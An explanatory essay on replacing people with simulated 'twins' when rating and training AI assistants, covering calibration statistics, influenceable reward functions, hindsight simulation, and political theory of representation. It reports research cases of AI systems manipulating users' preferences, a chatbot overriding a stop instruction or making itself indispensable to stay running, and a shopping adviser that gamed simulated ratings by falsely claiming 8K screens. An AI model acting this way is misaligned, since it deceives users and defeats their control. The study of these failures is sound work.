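In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgments correlated strongly with average human ratings of the same scenarios, and asked whether models could replace participants in moral psychology. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023), Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues accept the correlation but reject replacing participants with models.

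A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's ratings even when every one is wrong. If people rate five actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. Harding and colleagues make a broader argument, which applies even to a model that gives accurate averages for some populations. Suppose a researcher writes a new scenario and the model judges it in a surprising way. People might judge it the same way, or the model might have reacted to a detail that people would ignore. The researcher can't find out which without asking some people.

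Dillion and colleagues suggested treating a model's answers as weak evidence that slightly shifts a researcher's expectations, and Harding and colleagues agree that this is reasonable. For example, if a model judges controlled forest burns to be morally good, that is some reason to think people would too. But many sources of information shift expectations slightly without counting as experimental data.

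They also reject the hope that a future model could be accurate enough to make participants unnecessary. Training data record past opinion, and moral views can change quickly, as American attitudes to gay rights did in the 2000s. A company that retrained its model often would need a steady supply of new opinions from people. This argument limits how long a model can go without new opinions, but not how many people must supply them. If a few hundred were enough to keep a model of millions accurate, simulation would still save a lot of work.

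### Correcting the model with real answers

Statisticians have a method for using those few hundred people. Hullman and colleagues call it *statistical calibration*. The developers ask a random subsample of real users, have the model answer for each of the same people, and measure the average difference. They then add that difference to the model's overall result:

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − twin's answer) in the subsample.

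Suppose again that 46% of 10,000 simulated users approve. The developers also ask 500 real users, and approval among them is 12 points lower than among their simulated twins. The estimate of real users' approval is then 46 − 12 = 34%.

The simulated answers help correct the 500 people's own result when that subsample is slightly unusual. If 48% of their simulated twins approve, compared with 46% of the 10,000 simulated users, the developers have probably recruited people who are slightly more likely to approve than users overall. If 36% of the people themselves approve, the estimate is 46 + (36 − 48), again 34%. The model is wrong about the level of approval, but its answers still show that the subsample leans in one direction.

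To see how much precision this adds, count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0. The difference between a person and a twin is then −1, 0 or 1. If they disagree in 17% of pairs and the average difference is −0.12, the variance of the differences is 0.17 − 0.12², or about 0.156. The variance of the simulated answers is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.248. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√( 0.156 / 500 + 0.248 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.018,

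which is 1.8 points. For the 500 people alone, it is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 500), or 2.1 points. Adding 10,000 simulated answers to 500 human ones therefore gives the precision of about 670 people.

Even this gain depends on good twins. The 17% is not far above the 12% that the gap itself makes unavoidable. If more than about 23% disagreed, the correction would make the estimate less precise than the 500 people alone. A refined version, *prediction-powered inference*, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the model:

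estimate = human average − λ × (average of the paired twins − average of all simulated answers).

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. The researcher chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so with enough data, a poor model does not make the estimate less precise. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

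Combining real and simulated respondents has so far brought smaller gains than Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University suggested when he told Key it was "kind of like magic". Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which 100,000 simulated decisions raised the effective number of human decisions from 10,000 to at most 11,275. Another team started with 100 human answers to each of two large social surveys and raised the effective number by up to 14%. Better models would help, but only to a point, because people's answers are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows them well.

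The correction doesn't require an accurate model, but it does require several other things:

- The 500 people must be a random sample of the population that the simulated users represent, or the developers must know how to reweight them. If only enthusiasts reply, the correction will be wrong in their favour.
- The model must not have learned from the 500 people's answers, since it would then look more accurate on them than on everyone else.
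- The developers must use the same question, model and instructions for both sets of simulated answers.
- The subsample must be large enough to estimate the gap, and even then any single estimate can miss.

Simply pooling the two groups is much worse. If the developers counted 500 people and 10,000 simulated users as 10,500 respondents, they would report 45.4% approval, because the simulated users would outnumber the people twenty to one and largely determine the result. 50+1 excludes both fully simulated surveys and those that mix human and simulated answers from its averages. That is sensible when it can't tell how a pollster has combined the two, although a properly corrected estimate is as valid as the human sample it is based on.

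Hullman and colleagues also set out the conditions for omitting the human subsample. The experiment's scenarios, and others like them, must be absent from the model's training data, which companies seldom publish. The model's errors must also not bias the estimate being studied, and they can do so even when the model is highly accurate. Errors that cancel in the total can still distort a comparison. If a model overstates approval by five points among younger users and understates it by five among older ones, it shifts the difference between the groups by ten points. In one test that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To know that a model had no such errors, a researcher would already have to know enough about people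 to make the simulation unnecessary.

They also raise the question of whether someone who has recruited enough people to measure and correct the model's error still needs the model. With 500 willing volunteers, the developers might reasonably prefer to recruit another 170. If each answer requires someone to spend a year with an assistant, the extra precision from the model is worth more.

### What the correction leaves alone

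The correction fixes only the average. In the example, 85 of the 500 people have a twin that gives the opposite answer to theirs, and the correction leaves those answers unchanged. If the developers learned that twins rate assistants one point too low on average, they could raise the rating given by the retired teacher's twin from 4 to 5, but the teacher herself gave an 8. They can learn very little about how she differs from her twin from how other people differ from theirs.

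Minorities are only slightly better off. If an assistant harms one user in ten, a random subsample of 500 will contain about 50 of the harmed users. The developers could estimate a separate correction for this group, but with the same variance as before, its standard error would be 5.6 points. They would also have to know which group to look at and recruit more of its members to get a precise estimate.

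The method also treats people's current answers as the truth. If the assistant has persuaded some of the 500 people to like what it does, the correction moves the simulated result towards those altered opinions.

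## Whether protection from manipulation justifies replacing the person

Asking real people corrects a simulation only if the AI system hasn't already changed their answers. Developers may therefore have a reason to use a stand-in even when asking is cheap and quick. If they made a person's digital twin before the system was introduced, the system can't raise its score by changing her opinion of it. But using the twin means trusting her earlier view over her later one, and she may have had good reasons to change her mind.

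### Scoring by the view of the moment

Most training methods treat what a person wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each time step *t* in their model, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, the person is in a *cognitive state* θₜ, and the system takes an action *a*ₜ. The cognitive state covers whatever affects how she evaluates the action, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can change her cognitive state as well as the state of the world.

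The same person may reward the same step differently in different cognitive states, so a training method has to use one of them, and usually the choice is implicit. One option is to score each step by the person's view at that step:

U(current view) = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ),

where R is the reward that a person in state θₜ gives to the step, and the sum runs over the *H* steps that training takes into account. In words, the system's score is the total of what the person thinks of each step at the time. A recommender system that learns from clicks works roughly like this, because each click records the user's reaction at that moment.

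Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He dislikes them at first and rates the first showing −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later showing +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Doing nothing is worth 10 per step to the original Bob and −100 to the converted one, according to values given with a second example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical.

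Doing nothing for *H* steps therefore earns 10*H*, while showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns 100(*H* − 1) − 100:

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays as soon as training looks more than two steps ahead, even though the original Bob would have rejected every showing.

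Waiting until the end to ask Bob makes this worse. The converted Bob approves of the first showing too, so converting him scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10. The retired teacher's 8 is also an after-the-fact rating. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots is similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the chatbot may have flattered them or hidden something in that answer.

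### Scoring by the first view

A twin made from an interview corresponds to a different rule, which scores every step by the person's view at the start:

U(initial view) = Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀).

The only change is that θ₀ replaces θₜ. If Bob starts as his original self, every showing now lowers the reward by 100, so converting him never increases the total. The system therefore leaves him alone no matter how far ahead it plans.

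Suppose, however, that Bob was already converted when the developers recorded his views. Each showing now adds 100 to the score and each pause subtracts 100, so the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happened to stop believing them, the system would gain by converting him again, because the score would still come from his old view. This is *reward lock-in*, in which a system scored by a person's past views gains by keeping those views fixed.

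Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic case in which developers learn what a therapy patient, Charlie, currently approves of, then train a chatbot on those preferences in simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them. New interviews might not help, because someone whom a system has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay there. It is also unclear when to hold the first interview, because everyone has already been exposed to advertising, other people's opinions and, increasingly, other AI systems.

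Scoring by the first view doesn't even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant serving this ambition urges him into poetry. He comes to hate it and rates each step −10, but the assistant's score stays high because his earlier self would have approved. The change in him did not itself raise the assistant's score, but the assistant still caused it by pursuing what he used to want.

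A fixed twin protects people by ignoring every change of mind, whatever caused it. It gives the same low score to an assistant that talked a user into quitting her choir and to one whose user discovered that she likes quiet mornings. In ordinary life, people can revise their plans without proving that the new plan is wiser. Sometimes, though, they want an earlier wish to bind them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks for some. It is hard to say which request should win, but Alice meant the first one as a rule for her future self. Someone who describes how she would like to live next year usually isn't setting such a rule.

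### Eight rules for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose view counts:

| What the rule rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each step, by the view at that step | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| All steps, by the final view | The system has a free hand to change people |
| All steps, by the first view | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
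| Each step, by the view the person would have held without the system | Ignores any improvement the system brings, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Each step, by the view at that step, provided the person's views develop as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Only the next step, by the current view | Limits what the system can do, and some influence pays at once |
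| All steps, by one view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Only behaviour that no view the person could hold finds worse than having no system | Often allows only doing nothing |

They find that every rule either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Looking only one step ahead isn't enough, because a system that does so has no incentive to avoid a misleading headline that wins a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

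The fourth rule relies on how the person would have felt if nobody had switched the system on, which is what an ideal stand-in would provide. But without the system, the would-be poet would have kept his ambition, so following this rule would also push him into the life he hates. The seventh rule includes proposals to serve the person's better-informed self, an old philosophical idea with its own difficulties.

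The last rule suggests an unusual use for twins. Developers could model several people that a user might become and give each of them a veto. In symbols, a policy π passes if

E[U | π, θ] ≥ E[U | no system, θ] for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, developers would then exclude any policy if another does better for some θ and no worse for the others. The original Bob would veto the conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing useful passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

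These small, invented examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. The analysis also assumes that developers already know every view a person might hold and how the system's actions would change it, which is information no twin can currently provide. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with perfect knowledge.

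### Telling a change of mind from manipulation

The second example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying on the couch scrolling through her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she is exercising, she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of converting Bob, but the actions and the ratings before and after are the same in both cases, so a rule that looks only at ratings must treat them alike. A low score from a twin and a high score from the person therefore can't settle whether she was manipulated, however accurate the twin is.

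Whether a person was persuaded or manipulated depends on how her view changed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews the usual criteria. *Rational persuasion* appeals openly to evidence and argument that anyone can question, and the person understands why her view changed and endorses the new one. *Manipulation* works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Someone who discovers it afterwards feels used and can't make sense of her own motives. *Deception* is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs.

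These criteria suggest fairly concrete questions about the emptied calendar. Did the assistant tell the truth about the choir, and did it mention that she saw certain friends only there? Did it raise the matter once, or every time she was tired? Would she have been surprised to learn why it made each suggestion?

Some cases will remain unclear. Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no sharp boundary, and give the selective use of true facts as an example. Diana's nudge might also fail a strict test, since it works on her mood more than her reason. But she might have agreed to it beforehand, and developers could ask her in an interview which ways of changing her mind she would accept. Carroll and colleagues note that such preferences can't be expressed directly in their model, although they matter for autonomy.

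The hardest practical problem is deciding who should apply the criteria. The person knows her own reasons best, but successful manipulation may leave her unaware of it, and a manipulative system would also have led her to endorse the change. Developers hold the records, but they profit from contented users. A twin is based on the interview and has no experience of the year, so it can show that the change is large but not explain it. That leaves independent people who can read the conversations and question the person. They would need her permission, since a year of conversations with an assistant contains much that is private.

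### Overruling someone for her own good

An assistant trained to serve a person's twin learns to serve a model of what she wants, which can affect what it does when she objects. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies the simplest kind of objection, telling a system to stop. Its example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, whose user may or may not want to continue.

A chatbot can stop at the right time in two ways. It can leave the user's judgment alone and do as she says, or it can work out what she values and act on that. One version of the second approach manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really values, and then does the opposite of what she said. It stops exactly when stopping is better for her. But if she comes to care about having her instruction obeyed, this chatbot leaves her worse off than if it had shut down, with an expected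 benefit of −1 compared with 0.

This version fails *non-obstruction*, a test of whether the person would still be in control if she changed her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes for every change of mind that leaves her alert if and only if it obeys her and ensures that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks it to stop whenever carrying on would be worse for her. A system that acts on the values it infers can fail the test even when the inference is right.

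A poor model of the person makes the problem worse. In one well-known method, a system learns a person's values by observing her, then helps her achieve them. Carey and Everitt point out that if such a system starts with wrong assumptions about her, it may ignore her instructions, including any she gives to correct it. The same could happen with an assistant trained on a twin's scores. If the twin wrongly represents her as always wanting a full week, the assistant may treat her request for a free morning as a lapse. The twin was meant to protect her judgment, but it would then give the assistant a reason to discount it.

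Obedience has a weakness too, because a system that has manipulated someone can safely obey her. The vigilance condition is meant to exclude this, but no known method guarantees vigilance without already knowing what the person values. Carey and Everitt also want the person to be no worse off after switching the system off than she would be under a neutral baseline. Otherwise, a system could keep itself running by becoming indispensable, for example by replacing her friends. Even a system that meets all three conditions could influence her mood or preferences, provided it did enough good to outweigh the harm.

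Developers can use simulated users to test how an assistant responds when users change their plans, without claiming that the simulations represent anyone. They could have thousands of simulated people change their plans halfway through a year, then check whether the assistant complies, argues or quietly restores the old plan. A failure would be a defect in the assistant even if the simulated people didn't resemble real ones.

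### When training finds a stand-in's mistakes

Replacing the person also gives the system a new judge to exploit. Suppose a twin badly overrates one reply in a thousand. A developer who checks the twin on eight replies has less than a 1% chance of seeing such a reply. But a training run that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one and reinforce it, so errors that hardly affect a survey can dominate training.

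Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. By 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had published *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which examined it in models that predict human ratings. It was still a practical problem in 2026, which is why Wang and colleagues had to cap their simulator's reward.

There is a clear example in shopping. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise simulated customers. The adviser could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose whether to buy, and judged which of two advisers had given better service. Liang, Hu and colleagues separately calculated the customer's true benefit:

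- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid $1,800 when a suitable television was available for $900 would therefore score 0.5.

When the simulated customers gave their ratings right after the conversation, one adviser's satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true benefit fell to −0.71. The adviser had learned to exaggerate, and in one conversation it claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did.

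An adviser trained in a similar way also misled real people. In an experiment with 200 participants, those who used it rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. The simulated customers had reproduced the human tendency to trust a confident answer that one can't check, and the adviser had learned to exploit it during training. A more faithful stand-in would not have prevented this, because it would have shared that weakness.

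Unlike these customers, a twin that scores a year once it is over takes no part in the conversations. But the twin still has to read some record of the year. If the assistant writes any of that record, such as the calendar entries or the summaries, it can influence the twin through what it writes.

### Showing the outcome before asking

Liang and colleagues propose keeping the rater and changing what the rater knows. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how things will turn out, and the adviser can raise her rating by making her too optimistic. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a second model first simulates the outcome of her decision. She then rates the advice with that outcome in front of her. The difference can be written as

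foresight value = E[benefit | the situation as the customer believes it to be],

hindsight value = E[benefit | the situation according to the outcome model].

The adviser can change what the customer believes, but it can't change the outcome model's information about the products if developers keep the conversation out of that model's input.

In the simulated tests, this raised the customers' true benefit from −0.71 to 0.18, while satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41. The outcome model didn't have to be very good. When the small adviser's own model simulated the outcomes, the true benefit was still 0.12. For the experiment with people, Liang and colleagues gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and assigned them to one of two advisers:

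| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why on-the-spot ratings are a poor basis for training. People liked both advisers about equally, although one had served them much worse. Their own ratings in hindsight were enough to tell the two apart, so there was no need to replace the people.

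The experiment is a limited test of the idea. Both advisers learned from simulated ratings, so it doesn't compare simulated raters with real ones. Participants shopped to meet fixed requirements that somebody else had set, and in hindsight they learned only whether the product had the required feature. Hindsight protects people from false beliefs about results, which are a large part of manipulation, but not from changes to their preferences, which are the hardest part. It wouldn't help Bob, who knows exactly what the system has shown him and likes it. If the harm lies in a changed preference, a rating given after the outcome reflects the person's final view, and judging by the final view is the rule that constrains the system least.

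A year of someone's life is also much harder to simulate than a purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Their mathematics shows how much can stay hidden. If people value each later month at a fraction γ of the month before, then after *N* months of hindsight the uncertainty that remains is at most

γ^(*N* + 1)

of the full range of possible outcomes. With γ = 0.9, this is 25% after one year and 2% after three. To judge a quiet first year, it might therefore be necessary to simulate the loneliness of the third.

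The adviser could still exploit the outcome model's own mistakes. It can't change them by talking to customers, but it can steer customers towards choices whose results the model overrates. For example, if the model always predicts that people enjoy free time, an assistant will learn to empty calendars, and every simulated outcome will seem to justify doing so.

### Real judges who are not the person affected

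Held-out evaluators avoid several of these problems. They differ from one another, which makes it harder for training to exploit one judge's quirks, although people share some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. They have also never used the assistant, so it has had no chance to change their tastes.

Held-out evaluators are judging someone else's life, and how much this weakens their judgments depends on what the developers ask. If asked whether the person had a good year, evaluators may substitute their own tastes for hers, and a sociable evaluator may mark down any year with an empty calendar. But they can judge the assistant's conduct, such as whether it misled her or kept pressing her, from the conversations about as well as she can, and perhaps better if she was the target of manipulation. They are therefore better suited to finding out how a view changed than to deciding whether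 the new view is right.

Evaluators also stop being held out once developers use their scores to train the next version of the assistant, because that version learns what impresses them, much as chatbots learn to impress paid raters. Developers would need to recruit new evaluators regularly and keep some whose scores they never use in training. They would also have to show evaluators the original conversations, because the assistant could influence them through a summary it wrote.

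Developers can take the person's rating out of the reward and still ask her how the year went, believe her, and act on her complaints. The system then can't raise its score by winning her approval. Whatever reward they use instead may give the system other incentives to influence her, but so may a twin's scores, as the would-be poet's case shows. Developers would lose a useful training signal, and they would also have to keep user ratings out of the choice between versions, because keeping the version users rate highest rewards those ratings even if they are never used in training. But the risk that a system will manipulate her rating justifies only taking that rating out of the reward, which is a much smaller step than letting a twin answer for her.

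Twins could still help evaluators decide which cases to examine, by flagging users whose ratings differ sharply from those of their twins. Suppose an assistant manipulates 20 of its 1,000 users. Suppose the twins flag 90% of those 20, and also 20% of everyone else because people change and twins make mistakes. The evaluators would then receive 214 cases, of which 18 involved manipulation. If the developers skipped the evaluators and replaced every flagged user's ratings with the twin's, they would protect those 18 people but overrule 196 others whom nobody had manipulated.

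## Who authorises a model of a person and who answers for it

If developers replace a user's rating with her simulated twin's, she can reasonably ask who gave the twin the right to overrule her and whom she can complain to. *Authorisation* means that a person has given another the right to speak for them. *Accountability* means that whoever speaks for others must answer to them, and that those others can correct or remove the speaker. A model of a person could be very accurate and still lack both authorisation and accountability.

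### What likeness leaves out

Political theorists still start from the distinctions that Hanna Pitkin drew in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin found several senses of the word, most of them with their own standard for judging a representative. Four bear on the retired teacher's twin, whose 4 the developers may use in place of her 8:

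| Sense of representing | What it requires | Does the twin have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The represented gave the representative the position | Only if the teacher agreed to this use |
| Accountability | The represented can demand reasons, and can punish or remove the representative | Only if the developers give her that power |
| Likeness | The representative resembles the represented | Yes, as far as the twin is accurate |
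| Acting for someone | The representative serves their interests and responds to their wishes | No, it only predicts her answer |

Better technology only makes the twin a closer likeness of the teacher. Pitkin objected that treating representation as likeness leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A sitter can't hold a portrait responsible for anything, however good it is. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, separates acting for someone, as a politician does for voters, from portraying someone, as a picture does. German has a different verb for each, while English uses "represent" for both. The twin portrays the teacher as someone who would give a 4. When the developers record that 4 as her rating, they treat the twin as if it were acting for her.

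Acting for someone also differs from imitating them. Pitkin imagines a man called Jones, who is bad with figures and sends a colleague to a financial conference in his place. Jones would give up in despair and probably make the wrong decision, but his colleague shouldn't do the same. For Pitkin, a representative serves the interests of people who can judge for themselves, in a way they don't object to. The representative may sometimes depart from their wishes, but a serious and lasting conflict suggests that something has gone wrong. The teacher gave an 8 and her twin gave a 4, which is such a conflict, and the twin can't resolve it by talking to her and reconsidering.

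A good reply to this draws on work by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Voters can control a politician by watching closely and punishing bad behaviour, but they can also pick someone who already wants what they want, which makes punishment matter much less. A faithful twin looks like an ideal choice, since it has no career or donors and was built to match the teacher's views. But Mansbridge still expects a well-chosen representative to explain their actions, preferably in a conversation where both sides can ask questions and check whether they still agree.

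If someone asks the twin why it gave a 4, it generates the reasons the teacher would probably give for a 4. Those may have little to do with why the model produced that number. The rating could depend on the wording of the model's instructions or on a badly written summary of the teacher's year. Only the people who built the twin and chose to use it can account for the rating.

### Spokespeople whom nobody appointed

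Many people in politics speak for others without having been elected. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, calls them *informal political representatives*. Some lead international movements, but one might also be a neighbour who happens to be free on the night of a council meeting. If the councillors take her to be speaking for the neighbourhood, she becomes its representative, even if she meant only to complain about her own street lamp.

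In Salkin's account in *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), the audience makes someone an informal representative. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in the American South that campaigning for social equality was folly, and he promised white Southerners the patient help of Black Americans. No one had elected him. But Salkin recounts that Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative of Black Americans, and two presidents later sought his advice in that role. Even his critic W. E. B. Du Bois acknowledged that the country treated him as Black Americans' spokesman.

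This account makes it harder for developers to avoid responsibility with a disclaimer. If they call the twin's score only an estimate but act on it as they would have acted on the teacher's own verdict, they have made the twin her representative. The same reasoning applies to a company that labels a silicon sample "for exploration only" and then uses it to choose a product.

Salkin also describes *conscripted* representatives, whom an audience treats as spokespeople without their knowledge or over their objections. A model has no wishes to override, but the person it is based on does. If the developers use the teacher's twin to find out what retired teachers in general want, they make her an unwitting spokeswoman for thousands of strangers, when she agreed only to an interview about her own life.

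Salkin, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, wants an audience to check four conditions before it treats someone as speaking for a group. It must be reasonable to think that the person knows enough to speak for the group. The person must be willing. The group must have authorised the person, or it must be true that the group would. And the audience must have answered any standing reason against treating this person as a spokesperson. Studies of fidelity address only the first condition. The third is harder to meet than it looks. Developers might try to show that the teacher would authorise the twin by asking the twin itself, but that would use the model as evidence of its own authority.

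Some groups have only unelected spokespeople to speak for them. American legislators, for example, rarely take up the housing problems of registered sex offenders because doing so could end their careers, so documentary makers and campaigners have done it instead. Salkin thinks people may speak for oppressed and marginalised groups without formal authorisation if they meet two sets of duties. "Justice without" duties concern how well they advance the group's aims when dealing with outsiders. "Democracy within" duties concern how they treat the group itself, and include consulting its members, being open with them, welcoming criticism and tolerating dissent. When the two conflict, the duties to the group's members normally take priority, so a good result doesn't usually excuse ignoring those members.

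A model can't owe anyone a duty, so these duties fall on the developers. Their position is unusual because they construct the spokesperson, choose the question, hear the answer and decide what to do about it, whereas Washington's white audience could not write his speech.

Salkin sorts the complaints that represented people may make into complaints about content, procedure and power. A more accurate model addresses complaints about content. If the twin's answers are exactly right, the teacher can't complain that it misstated her views, but she can still complain that nobody consulted her or that she had no way to stop it.

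### A dead man's statement in court

In May 2025, an Arizona court was about to sentence Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting in 2021. Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him, with his face and voice, addressed Horcasitas and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words and tried to express what she believed her brother would have said, although she had not forgiven Horcasitas herself.

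The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video and said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than the prosecution had requested. The defence filed notice of appeal within hours, and Horcasitas's lawyer expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had improperly relied on the video.

A person rather than a model supplied the simulated Pelkey's judgment, so the simulation wasn't fully a stand-in. But the case shows how an audience can attribute words to someone who never authorised them. Relatives of victims often tell a court what the dead person was like. If a sister says "I think my brother would have forgiven you", she is speaking as a living witness, and a judge can weigh how well she knew him. Expressing the same guess as "I forgive you", in the brother's voice, makes it sound like his own act.

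The court at least knew that Wales had written the statement, and she was there to answer for it. No one person produced the teacher's 4. It came from her interview, a language model, a set of instructions and a record of the year, and different people were responsible for each. The developers can still avoid confusing a guess with an act by recording "our model predicts that she would have given a 4" instead of "she gave a 4".

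### When responsibility spreads out

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, see two dangers in governments simulating how people will respond to a policy. The simulation may be wrong, and officials often can't find out, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt. An accurate simulation may also be used for a bad purpose. A model of a crowd could help plan an evacuation or an attack, and a model of immigrant families could help a government design better services for them or deport as many of them as possible.

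An accurate twin raises the same problem, because a developer who can use it to learn what the teacher would think of her year can also learn which argument would make her give up the choir. Someone therefore has to decide who may question the twin and for what purpose.

Luo and colleagues propose three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs an important decision.

Simulations of marginalised groups should not be treated as neutral technical results. Better data alone can't make them neutral, because the records that researchers would use to check them are partly the product of past discrimination. Suppose few disabled people apply for a grant because the agency's offices have stairs. A simulation that predicts few applications would match the agency's records, and the agency might conclude that disabled people don't want the grant. Luo and colleagues want developers to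 calibrate such models together with the communities concerned, check them against what those communities report, and disclose which differences between people the models miss. If developers can't do this for a group, they should leave it out and say so prominently. Otherwise a provisional figure can enter the official record and become the baseline for later models.

Luo and colleagues argue that people should not be simulated without their participation. They want these people to help design the simulation, check it and interpret its results. Rather than only commenting on finished results, people would help decide what to simulate, whose behaviour to include and which outcomes to measure. Before officials act on the results, the people affected should receive them in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute them.

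Simulations should not be used without accountability. When a decision based on a simulation does harm, the model's developer, the body that commissioned it and the policymaker can each blame the others, and the people harmed can't tell who decided what. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why simulations appeal to politicians.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI assistant. Suppose that next year's version, trained on twins' scores, keeps booking outings for a recently widowed man who wants to be left alone. The company that supplied the language model didn't know how anyone would use it. The contractor that built the twins promised only that they would match people's interviews, and they did. The developers relied on the contractor's accuracy figures. Each may have done its job competently, but nobody decided that the assistant should keep booking outings for him.

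Luo and colleagues want the official record to name the person or body responsible for every important choice, including who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who checked it. For the assistant, the record would also have to name whoever decided that a simulated twin's rating of 4 should count for more than a teacher's rating of 8.

They also want someone other than the commissioning body to control the checks, because developers can build many versions of a twin. If five versions give the assistant 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, a company that wants a good result can keep the last one and present its 7 as her likely opinion. Each version might look reasonable by itself, so an independent checker would have to see all five.

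Finally, people affected need a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use. Luo and colleagues think the other safeguards are unenforceable without this. American anti-discrimination law, for instance, offers remedies when a policy harms protected groups more than others, but a claimant needs a decision that she can trace to an identifiable actor, and she may be unable to find one if choices inside the simulation are undisclosed.

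This short workshop paper argues from principle and offers no evidence that the three conditions would work. They may also be too strict for a company testing a chatbot's tone, since the company has much less power over people than a government does. One requirement conflicts with the reason for having a twin that an assistant can't influence. Luo and colleagues count any disagreement between the model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. By that rule, the teacher's 8 would prove her twin wrong even if the assistant had manipulated her. The requirement makes more sense for checking twins on matters the assistant hasn't influenced.

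In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism": people appear to speak, but a technical expert chooses their words. Neuman argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government required to consult a community can't do so by asking a model what the community would say.

Neuman's draft explores whether language models, which learn from the writing of many kinds of people, could offer a less partial view of justice than any one person can. Neuman thinks well-tested simulated people could help policymakers anticipate objections and notice neglected arguments, but that the people concerned must be able to correct how a model represents them, contest how much weight it gives their views, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice. The charge of ventriloquism is therefore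 an objection to one way of using models rather than to simulation itself, and developers could answer it by giving people those powers.

### Letting people build their own stand-ins

People could help make their own twins. The teacher could read and correct the description the model works from, then try out the twin and approve it before anyone used it. She would then have authorised the twin, and she could judge its accuracy better than any researcher.

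In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents meant to represent their preferences about household energy. Participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description written in the second person. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected and added to this description, then answered three questions about energy policy and saw how their *agent*, the model working from the description, answered them. When the two answers differed a lot, Fell had the description updated with what the participant had said and repeated the test.

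The participants asked for additions about their health, their families and, in one case, a preference for beautiful windows over a warm house. They also toned down compliments, sometimes reluctantly. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

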